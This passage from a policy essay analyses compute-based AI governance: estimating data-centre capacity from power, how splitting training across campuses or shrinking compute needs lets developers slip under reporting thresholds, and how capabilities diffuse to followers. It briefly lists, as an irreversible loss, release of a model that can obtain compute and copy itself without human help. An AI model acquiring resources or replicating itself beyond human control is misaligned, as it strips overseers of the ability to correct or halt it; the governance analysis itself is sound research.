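4. Eight such buildings have 824 megawatts and a little over a million H100-equivalents.

Epoch often knows only a site's power. It then infers the chip type from the site's owner and opening date, and estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the watts each chip of that type needs.

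Together, the eight buildings can perform about 2 x 10^21 8-bit operations per second. That is twenty times the level at which the revoked 2023 executive order required owners to report a cluster, so Abilene would exceed it even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of two. At 40 per cent of full speed, the site could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about 34 hours.

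The amount of computing power a site gets from each megawatt depends heavily on its chips. Abilene gets about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia gets about 480. A developer using Huawei's chips would need more than 2 gigawatts to match Abilene. If US export controls force Chinese developers to use less efficient chips, the controls may therefore make large Chinese sites easier to spot.

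Better chips, however, make any fixed amount of compute harder to see, because each generation needs less space and power to provide it. The Shackelford site will use later Nvidia models, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million H100-equivalents on 1,400 megawatts, or about 2,600 per megawatt. With those chips, Abilene's entire computing capacity would need only about 390 megawatts. A cluster that just reached the 2023 order's threshold would need about 41 megawatts with Abilene's chips and 20 with Shackelford's, both well below the 100 megawatts under which Epoch finds data centres harder to locate. Frontier sites are becoming easier to see only because developers keep making them bigger.

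### Splitting a training run across campuses

Pilz and colleagues calculate that if past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial facility uses. They suggest that companies might avoid needing so much power at one site by dividing a training run among several. Barnett treats such distributed training as one of the main ways a developer could escape a limit on large training runs.

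How visible the locations remain depends on the size of each site. If a developer divided Abilene's capacity among eight campuses, each would need 103 megawatts, roughly the smallest size that Epoch tries to track in the United States. If it used eighty, each would need about 10 megawatts, and some could be inside ordinary commercial data centres. A company that is short of power would be more likely to link a few very large campuses, because every extra site makes it harder to keep the chips working together. An observer would then have several sites to list instead of one. A developer trying to avoid detection would prefer the eighty small sites, but would have to accept a slower or more expensive run.

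The observer would no longer be able to tell which campuses were working together. From above, eight campuses training one model look the same as eight campuses serving chatbot users. A single site poses a milder version of this problem, because its owner may divide it among many jobs and customers. An observer can therefore use its capacity to estimate how large a training run it could support, but not to determine what it is running. Once developers can train across campuses, the upper limit on a run is all the computing power a developer owns or rents, which can't be determined from satellite images.

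Barnett suggests that governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, limiting the memory of unmonitored ones, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces. He acknowledges that monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive and that a competent adversary might disguise its traffic. These measures are aimed at developers with many small sites. The objection does less to weaken the case when a developer has a few large campuses, because the government would still know where to send inspectors.

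### If spending stalled

The frontier stays concentrated only while bigger training runs keep producing better models and someone can pay for them, and the money could run short first. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, leaving them more reliant on borrowing or savings, as listed in its *AI data centers*. In August, after examining how Anthropic was funding its expansion, it concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. Even so, it did not expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

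If investors withdrew while larger runs still produced better models, the existing sites would remain the best places to train. The list would stay accurate for a while, and might get shorter as weaker companies dropped out. But matching those sites would become cheaper. Epoch finds that the cost of a data centre per watt hardly changes from one generation of chips to the next, so a site that needs half the power costs about half as much. Abilene's computing capacity cost about $31 billion. The same capacity built with the chips planned for Shackelford would cost about $15 billion, which more companies and governments could afford. A pause of several years would let them catch up with the largest existing sites, using smaller buildings that are harder to find.

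Larger training runs might also stop producing much better models, or a new method might produce such models with far less compute. In either case, the large sites would probably still be busy running models for users, and satellite images would show the same buildings and cooling units. But a list of those sites would no longer indicate where new capabilities were likely to appear first.

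## The case that capability behind the frontier escapes the rules

A government with a complete list of the world's largest AI sites would know where new capabilities were likely to appear first, but not where they spread afterwards. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can run on a cluster of only a few. On this view, rules about large clusters cover where a capability starts but miss most of the places it later reaches.

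Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still wants governments to control compute, so that they can halt frontier training if they ever decide they must. His plan would ban training runs above a set size and move all but the smaller clusters into monitored data centres. He fears this will stop being feasible before governments decide to do it. The rules now in force require far less, but many of the developments he lists would weaken them too.

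A capability can spread in three main ways. People can copy the original model's weights, train an equivalent model with less compute, or train a smaller model on the original's outputs.

### Copying released weights

The hardware someone needs to run a downloaded model depends mainly on how much memory its weights take up. For a model with 32 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, the sum is short:

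1. 32 billion parameters x 4 bits = 128 billion bits.
2. A byte is 8 bits, so the weights take up 16 billion bytes, or 16 gigabytes.

Even with the few gigabytes needed for the text it is working on, the model fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, it would need 64 gigabytes. Compression usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, but it lets ordinary buyers run this one, and neither KYC rules nor cluster reporting would cover them.

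Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about a terabyte, some 60 times as much. Holding them takes thirteen 80-gigabyte H100s, or one server with eight 141-gigabyte H200s. Few people own such a server, but a small company could buy or rent one. Its eight chips come to about 1 per cent of the limit in the November 2026 rule. A cloud company would know that it had rented out the server, but would have little reason to look into such a small job.

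### Training an equivalent for less

A developer who can't get a model's weights may still be able to reproduce its capability, because training methods improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 but beats it on a range of benchmarks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that, each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold and better chips provide about 1.3 times as much computing power per dollar. Together, these would reduce the cost of a given capability nearly fourfold a year. Even without better chips, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

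Distillation is a shortcut to the same end. The developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" model, which is easier than learning everything from raw text. Epoch AI's informal essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and took 3 per cent as much compute to train.

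That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Developers and researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute, so distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency even though it depends on an earlier, larger run. Distillation also mostly spreads capabilities that already exist. A developer needs access to a more capable teacher, which the owner of a closed model can refuse. But a regulator who sees only the smaller run may not know that a teacher was involved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check whether developers have used distillation to get around a compute threshold.

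Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many small sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan expect this to make large runs harder to detect, but not to reduce the compute they need (*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025).

### How a fixed threshold ages

A threshold counts operations, but the capability that a given number of operations can produce rises every year. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall from C1 to C2 is:

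time in years = log(C1 / C2) / log(r)

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 x 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The 758 H100s that just exceed the November limit can perform about 2.3 x 10^24 operations in 90 days. They could train an equivalent of GPT-4 in that time once the computation needed had fallen by a factor of 8.7.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates the annual fall at a factor of 3. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate a factor of 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Scher (2025) estimates a factor of 60 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The table shows how long a GPT-4 equivalent would take to reach three levels at each rate.

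| Compute needed falls to | What the level represents | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | EU AI Act threshold | 8 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 2.3 x 10^24 | 758 H100s for 90 days | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 6 months |
| 10^23 | 33 H100s for 90 days | 4.8 years | 3.0 years | 1.3 years |

At any of these rates, a model equivalent to GPT-4 would have dropped below the EU threshold within a year. Few people would now consider GPT-4 dangerous, but the same would happen to a dangerous model, whatever amount of compute it started from.

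A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, because frontier developers keep using more compute. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Ansari reports a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. That would keep the list of regulated models short, but it would also exempt more of the models that use less compute to match the capability of earlier ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more of those models, along with many harmless ones.

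### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates cover different periods. One counts only gains from pre-training, while others also include some of the gains from post-training, the later work that turns the pre-trained model into a useful assistant or a reasoning system.

| Source | What it covers | Annual fall | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
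| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, leaving out distilled ones | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Models from 2023 to 2025, distilled ones included | 16 or 60 times | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's essay | Its author's judgement of the evidence | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are statistical and others are personal judgements. The first comes from a later calculation with updated data, reported in Epoch AI's essay. All the ranges are very wide, largely because few developers publish how much compute they used.

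Ho and colleagues show how much can depend on a few models. They first combine results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. They then assume that:

capability = k x log(training compute) + b

Here *k* measures how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. Only three such families had enough data, all from Meta with four models each, and their average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But one family alone would have given a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, because the formula attributes more of the improvement to better methods when extra compute seems to have helped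 less.

Scher uses a simpler approach. He takes a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then draws a line through them. Depending on the score, the lines show the compute needed falling by a factor of about 2 to 30,000 a year. The weighted average is 57, which he rounds to 60, and the median is 16.

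The steepest line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which came out about a week before Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude reached the same level with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher acknowledges that algorithms didn't improve tenfold in that week. When he removed Grok 3 and another model that a critic had questioned, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median looks like the safer figure. His overall guess is 20.

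Some of this difference arises because the studies measure different things. Scher measures "catch-up", meaning how quickly later developers can match a result with less compute, using whatever help is available. That includes distillation, which Ho and colleagues try to exclude in order to isolate the contribution of a model's own training run. Catch-up is more relevant to setting a threshold, since outside help in building a dangerous model doesn't make it less dangerous. The higher rates already include the savings from distillation, so adding those savings on top would count them twice.

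Catch-up rates can still mislead, because newer developers may train their models to do well on the benchmarks, and because reasoning models use extra compute when they run, which these estimates don't count. In one of Scher's comparisons, a Chinese model from the Qwen3 series used about a tenth of the training compute of a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, and still beat it. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model cost more to run, because it wrote much longer answers.

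In Scher's data, the compute needed to reach roughly GPT-4's level fell by a factor of 8.6 a year between March 2023 and July 2025. At that rate, it would have taken about one year for matching GPT-4 to come within reach of 758 H100s.

### Whether small runs gain as much

The threshold would become outdated more slowly if better methods mainly helped developers with huge clusters. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with old and new methods. They wanted to know what produced the total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which had earlier been estimated at 22,000-fold.

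They started with a small version of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and replaced its newer features with older ones. Each time, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most features cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, together cut it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for changes they couldn't test brought the total to about 76.

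They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach modest performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a better level. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 x 10^22 operations, their figure for compute budgets in 2023. At that size, they estimate that all the changes since 2012 produce a gain of 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. Most of the gain comes from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more in larger runs.

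If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looked like steady invention came from developers using a few good methods on ever larger clusters. Scaling up in this way wouldn't make an old capability cheaper to reproduce, and it would make past rates of progress a poor guide to future ones. Their example is a Transformer variant that seems to gain 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers.

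Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also concludes that some advances help only at large scale. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested a related effect statistically and judged it negligible, though Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test it in detail. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million parameters, and their results for large runs depend on extrapolating the LSTM's performance by about five orders of magnitude.

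Their small runs are also far smaller than the ones that matter here. They find gains of under 100 times at around 10^15 to 10^16 operations, while a single H100 can perform about 3 x 10^21 in 90 days and 758 of them can perform hundreds of times more. The result is a good reason to doubt that a gain at the frontier carries over fully to someone with one graphics card, but it gives little reason to doubt this for a company renting several hundred chips. Scher's estimates also compare models at the same level of capability, so larger clusters can't easily explain them. Better training data, distillation and post-training seem more likely explanations.

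A strict compute threshold could also encourage research that makes the threshold obsolete. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scale, but suggests that a long-term limit on compute might lead developers to find algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

### A small share of a large number

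Supporters of cluster reporting can point out that most computing power may stay in large, known data centres even as more people buy chips. Barnett replies that this share matters less than the number of chips governments can't track, because a developer needs only enough of them for one dangerous training run.

Suppose the world had 30 million H100-equivalents and governments could account for 99 per cent of them. The other 300,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about ten days, if someone could gather them and use them together. A run the size of GPT-4's would take about 6,500 chips for 90 days, or one in every 4,600 in the world. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, an equivalent run two years later would take about 180 chips for the same 90 days.

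The number of untracked chips can also grow while their share shrinks. If the world's stock tripled and the untracked share fell from 1 per cent to half a per cent, there would be 50 per cent more untracked chips. Barnett expects some untracked chips to come from smuggling and from sales to smaller countries. Governments might also stockpile chips if they expected a ban, or refuse to let rivals inspect chips at military sites.

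Nobody knows what a dangerous model needs, so it is unclear how many untracked chips would be too many. Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return, and takes this as a reason to start tracking chips early. The lack of clear points also means that his argument can't show that the world is close to one.

### Losses that governments can't reverse

Barnett sorts the ways of losing control into those that governments could reverse, those they could reverse only with difficulty, and those that are "almost impossible" to reverse. The last group has five members:

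- continued algorithmic progress;
- new methods that need much less training compute, or that gain capability by using more compute when a model runs;
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model;
- the release of a model that can operate, obtain computing power and copy itself without human help.

He puts losing track of existing chips in the middle group because governments could in principle find them again, though elsewhere in the paper he says this might also be effectively irreversible if chips spread widely enough. He considers a state's refusal to accept inspections reversible, since its leaders could change their minds. These classifications are his own judgements, and the reasons for them differ in strength, since nobody can make researchers forget a published method but a government could buy or seize chips.

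Even an unreleased model is hard to take back. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips, and the developer may have saved others. Even if the developer deleted every copy, it might be unable to prove this to another government. If the weights go only to a limited group, the authorities might stop them from spreading further but would struggle to confirm that they had. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, a government would have to control every machine that could run the model. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent such models from being trained, rather than rely on containing them afterwards.

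### Open models from large clusters

Someone has to train an open model before anyone can download it, and the most compute-intensive open models have come from a few companies with large clusters. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations includes Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 x 10^25, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, at 1.8 x 10^25. At the efficiency assumed earlier, training the Meta model would have taken more than 12,000 H100s running for 90 days. A government could have known about both companies and their clusters before they released anything, and could have asked them to test their models and withhold any that proved dangerous.

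The same is true of many distilled models, since a large teacher model had to exist first. Cluster rules could therefore apply to the source of some of this spread, though not to every copy. Kryś and colleagues add that releasing a model doesn't immediately spread its capabilities widely, because few people can afford the chips needed to serve many users. They also expect the largest companies to keep their lead.

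This reply works less well as training requires less computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in September 2025. It was the first model in Scher's main analysis to reach the highest score he considered, but Epoch AI estimates that training it took only 3.8 x 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's threshold and would take about 1,200 H100s 90 days, drawing a little under two megawatts. A government could still have watched DeepSeek because it is well known, but the size of this training run wouldn't have drawn attention to the company. A government also needs authority over the developer, which the US doesn't have over a company training in China.

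Limits on serving many users do little to stop someone who needs only one copy of a model. Knowing who trained the model and where helps against that threat only if the government acts before the weights are released. By the time it learns that the model is dangerous, thousands of people may already have the weights.

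## The case that both trends hold and the rules buy time

Falling training costs let small companies reproduce older frontier models and let the largest companies build better ones. Some researchers therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at a few large, visible sites and spread later to developers nobody is watching. On this view, governments can't stop the spread by overseeing large clusters, but they can learn what is coming early enough to prepare.

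### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give this view a formal model. Hardware determines how many operations a developer's money buys, and algorithms determine how well a model trained with those operations performs:

performance = f_a(f_h(money spent))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, such as accuracy on a test. Pilz and colleagues call the combination "compute efficiency". They don't assume a particular shape for either function, but simple multiplication is good enough for rough calculations:

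effective compute = money spent x efficiency

Models trained with more effective compute perform better. As efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Many more people could afford that classifier by 2021, but anyone with $1,000 to spend could train a better one.

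Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget and the same efficiency. As efficiency improves, the investor is the first to reach the performance at which some dangerous capability appears, because it has the most money. The company reaches it later, and the individual later still. By the time the company has that capability, the investor may have found a more dangerous one.

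In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz make an exception for specialised biological models, which may need little compute. Pilz and colleagues also warn that the leading developer may not notice some of its model's capabilities until after release, when malicious users already have access. A government that knows where the large clusters are will therefore get little warning unless someone tests the models trained there.

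### How long a follower takes

Suppose the leader spends *k* times as much as a follower, both budgets stay constant, and efficiency grows by a factor of *e* each year. The formula for how a fixed threshold ages also gives the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, with the gap in budgets in place of the gap in operations:

years to catch up = ln(k) / ln(e)

If the follower spends a hundredth of the leader's budget and efficiency grows fourfold a year, efficiency gains take ln 100 / ln 4, or about 3.3 years, to make up the difference. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, they take 2 years.

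| Follower's budget | Efficiency grows 4 times a year | 10 times a year | 30 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's | 1.7 years | 1 year | 8 months |
| A hundredth | 3.3 years | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| A hundred-thousandth | 8.3 years | 5 years | 3.4 years |

Fourfold growth roughly matches the older estimates for algorithms and hardware together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets a similar figure, 3.5 times a year for algorithms alone, from the growing length of the tasks AI systems can complete. When Ho and colleagues directly compared models of similar capability, the compute needed fell by a median factor of about 10 a year, but the results ranged from 2 to 400 and they consider the method unreliable. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Scher's estimates somewhat too high but the older figure of 3 too low, and suggested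 about 10 to 30.

The bottom row of the table roughly represents someone with one chip following a developer with 100,000. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. On these assumptions, a single GPU would be enough three to eight years after a frontier cluster first trained such a model. It would take longer if, as Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments, better algorithms help small training runs less than large ones.

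The leader's budget doesn't stay constant in practice. Pilz and colleagues report that training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020 and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, an increase of about 2.8 times a year. This doesn't change how long the follower takes to reach the leader's *present* level, because that level is fixed. But it does make later capabilities harder to match. If the leader's spending grows by a factor of *s* each year, the follower's delay in matching a capability that the leader first reaches *T* years from now is:

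delay in years = (ln(k) + T x ln(s)) / ln(e)

If the leader's budget is a hundred times the follower's today and triples each year, while efficiency grows fourfold a year, the delay is 3.3 years for a capability that exists now and 5.7 years for one that first appears three years from now. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses similar rates and finds that a follower with a fixed budget moves along the leader's path at about 55 per cent of the leader's speed.

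The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long a restriction on compute can delay a follower. Cutting the follower's compute budget to a tenth delays it by 1.7 years if efficiency grows fourfold a year, or by one year if it grows tenfold. To get the same delay again, a government would have to cut the budget by another factor of ten.

All these figures assume that the follower trains its own model without help from the leader's. A follower can catch up much sooner by distilling the leader's model, and immediately if the leader publishes the weights or someone steals them. Open models have usually trailed closed ones by months. Pilz and colleagues therefore want developers to be cautious about releasing weights.

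### Using the time before a capability spreads

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period". They want governments to require the largest developers to test their models and share what they find, and cloud companies to check their customers and be able to shut down harmful models quickly. For example, officials who learned early that a model could help design pathogens could tighten controls on laboratory equipment before similar models became common.

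Reporting requirements like those in the revoked 2023 order would help with this more directly than the November 2026 remote-access rule. That rule may slow some Chinese followers, but it doesn't require anyone to disclose what a new model can do.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner makes a similar argument in response to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. She agrees that such models may be coming and that a single attack could be catastrophic, but thinks indefinite restriction would be ineffective and would threaten freedom.

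Toner distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing has a frontier target, so it can concentrate on the largest training runs. A government that wants to stop novices from engineering smallpox has a fixed-capability target, and that capability gets cheaper to reach every year. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large stockpiles, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

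Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences, many of which don't involve AI, such as stockpiles of protective equipment. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a capability, so better testing and forecasting can start it earlier, and delaying the release of open models can extend it. She therefore supports some limits on the spread of models, but only for long enough to prepare. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

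*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes this preparation more precisely as adaptation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. The term comes from climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means coping with the warming that happens anyway.

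In their framework, developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Restrictions on models act on the early steps, while adaptation acts on the later ones. One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons company's staff into giving away access to its files:

- **Avoidance** makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The company could hide its employees' contact details, and the state could punish offenders.
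- **Defence** stops the use from causing the initial harm. The company could train staff to recognise such emails and limit who can open sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after the harm has occurred. The company could keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief couldn't be sure what to believe.

Bernardi and colleagues also describe a resilient society as one that does well at a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. They list reports on compute use and the registration of large training runs among the earliest sources of information for this cycle, because these can indicate where new capabilities are likely to appear. But this information does not guarantee a timely response. They point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI may create new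 problems faster than institutions can respond.

Toner shares this worry and wouldn't be optimistic if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. A buffer could also end suddenly if someone found a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Anthropic tested this approach early, in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. The company withheld the model from general release but shared its capabilities with selected defenders. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, suggests that if other developers did the same, a six-month lag before open models caught up could give defenders time to act, though it adds that much depends on who counts as a defender.

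The early results aren't encouraging. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that Mythos and other new models have sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities but not their repair. A hospital that knows about a flaw but hasn't fixed it is still exposed when attackers get a similar model. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the central national security risk is that defenders won't keep pace with attackers, who have stronger incentives to automate and fewer obstacles. These accounts show that a warning doesn't automatically lead to a repair, but they cover only a few months, so they can't show whether defenders would do better with more time.

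### Whether the leader's advantage lasts

The time before a capability spreads is more useful if defenders still have better models afterwards. Pilz and colleagues suggest that defenders could use frontier models to find software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. But Pilz and colleagues expect the leader's advantage to shrink on tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs for recognising handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves them.

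Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something similar could happen to language models in general. By "meek" models they mean those trained or run on a limited budget. Their argument concerns a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. They use an established formula for how loss falls with effective training compute, *C*:

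loss = 1070 x C^(-0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because some of the text is unpredictable. Doubling the compute removes only about a tenth of the rest.

They then compare two developers who both start by spending $1,000 on a model. One keeps spending that amount on each model, while the other increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit equally from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year. The table applies their formula to these rates and leaves out the fixed 1.7.

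| Years from start | Leader's spending on a model | Follower's remaining loss | Leader's remaining loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap is largest after 3.3 years and then closes, even though the leader's spending continues to grow. The leader has little loss left to remove, while the follower keeps improving through shared progress. The timing depends heavily on the exponent that describes how loss falls with compute. With an older estimate of that exponent, the gap peaks after about ten years.

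Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", a period when large developers are far ahead and trusted organisations could learn to make powerful models safe before everyone has them. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a small group could use this period to accumulate power.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. They compared the best models overall with the best that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and found that scores on a general knowledge test had converged quickly. But this comparison shows what people can afford to run, and those models may have been very expensive for someone else to train. They had no data on training budgets, so they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, and they call the result inconclusive.

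The theory also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Such models could acquire skills that human text doesn't contain. Small differences in loss can also hide large differences in ability. Only a tiny fraction of ordinary text involves arithmetic, for example, so a model that can't add might predict text almost as well as one that can.

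### Why the measure matters

All three also worked on *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which examines when the argument holds for other measures of performance. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *b* each year and the follower's by a smaller factor, *a*. Fogelson and colleagues call a performance measure *P* "meek" if, for any such *a* and *b* greater than 1, the gap between them eventually disappears:

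P(b^t x C) - P(a^t x C) approaches 0 as t grows

The paper calls a performance measure "mighty" if the gap between leader and follower persists and "meek" if it closes. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, as long as extra compute never makes performance worse, because leader and follower approach the same limit.

A measure with no upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log(C)), which is itself extremely slow, assuming its growth is reasonably regular. The logarithm of the leader's compute grows by ln(b) each year and the follower's by ln(a), so the gap between them keeps widening on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithm is taken again, the gap settles at a constant, ln(ln(b) / ln(a)), or about 0.6 at the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use. The follower closes the gap completely only if the measure grows even more slowly.

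A model's success rate on a fixed task has an upper limit of 100 per cent. The length of task it can complete half the time has no such limit. Yet both can depend on the same thing, the chance of an error at each step. If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is:

steps = ln(0.5) / ln(1 - error rate)

Suppose the leader makes a tenth as many errors as the follower, and both later cut their error rates by a factor of ten.

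| | Error rate per step | Success on a ten-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, earlier | 1% | 90.4% | 69 |
| Leader, earlier | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 |
| Follower, later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 |
| Leader, later | 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 |

The gap in success rates shrinks from about 9 percentage points to 1, while the gap in task length grows from 624 steps to 6,238. Someone who needs a ten-step job done would soon stop caring which model they used, but anyone handing over a project of several thousand steps would still need the leader's model.

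Fogelson and colleagues apply this to the "time horizon" measured by METR, which tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that it has a 50% chance of completing. They imagine a follower that matched the frontier when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and has kept the same budget since. By their formula, the gap in success rates peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 for one-hour tasks, and at about 47 points in early 2028 for four-hour tasks. Both gaps then shrink towards zero, while the gap in time horizon keeps growing. They describe these as stylised estimates, not forecasts, and the calculation assumes that time horizons keep doubling every seven months.

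A follower can reach a fixed level of danger on either kind of measure. If completing a four-hour task is enough to cause serious harm, a follower's model that can do so is dangerous even if the leader's model can by then work for months. Fogelson and colleagues therefore conclude that, for capabilities with a limit, compute controls act as "a delay rather than a permanent ceiling". But the leader's extra capability could make a large difference to someone defending against the follower's model. A chess program on a cheap phone, for example, can beat any human but may still lose to a stronger program with more computing power.

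Whether defenders can use such an advantage depends on the kind of attack. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein-prediction model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. They also worry about models that no one can control, since a more advanced version might be no safer to use for defence. Even if the leading developers recognised the danger and refused to deploy such a model, falling costs would eventually let someone less careful build one. Toner limits her argument to misuse because societies have often adapted to new tools in the hands of criminals and terrorists, but have no experience with machines more capable than people.

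## How far trailing models lag, and whether the lag is growing

The catching-up formula implies that a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget needs one to three years to train its own model to match today's frontier. Anyone who downloads released weights can match it much sooner. In 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly two to nine months, depending mostly on the test used. Models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card trail by about a year.

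People often quote one of these figures where they need the other. A police force worried about criminals with gaming PCs needs the graphics-card lag, while one worried about a gang that can rent a server needs the lag for open models of any size. Both figures count from the day a company releases a closed model. The developer may have had that model for months by then, so the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

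### Open models of any size

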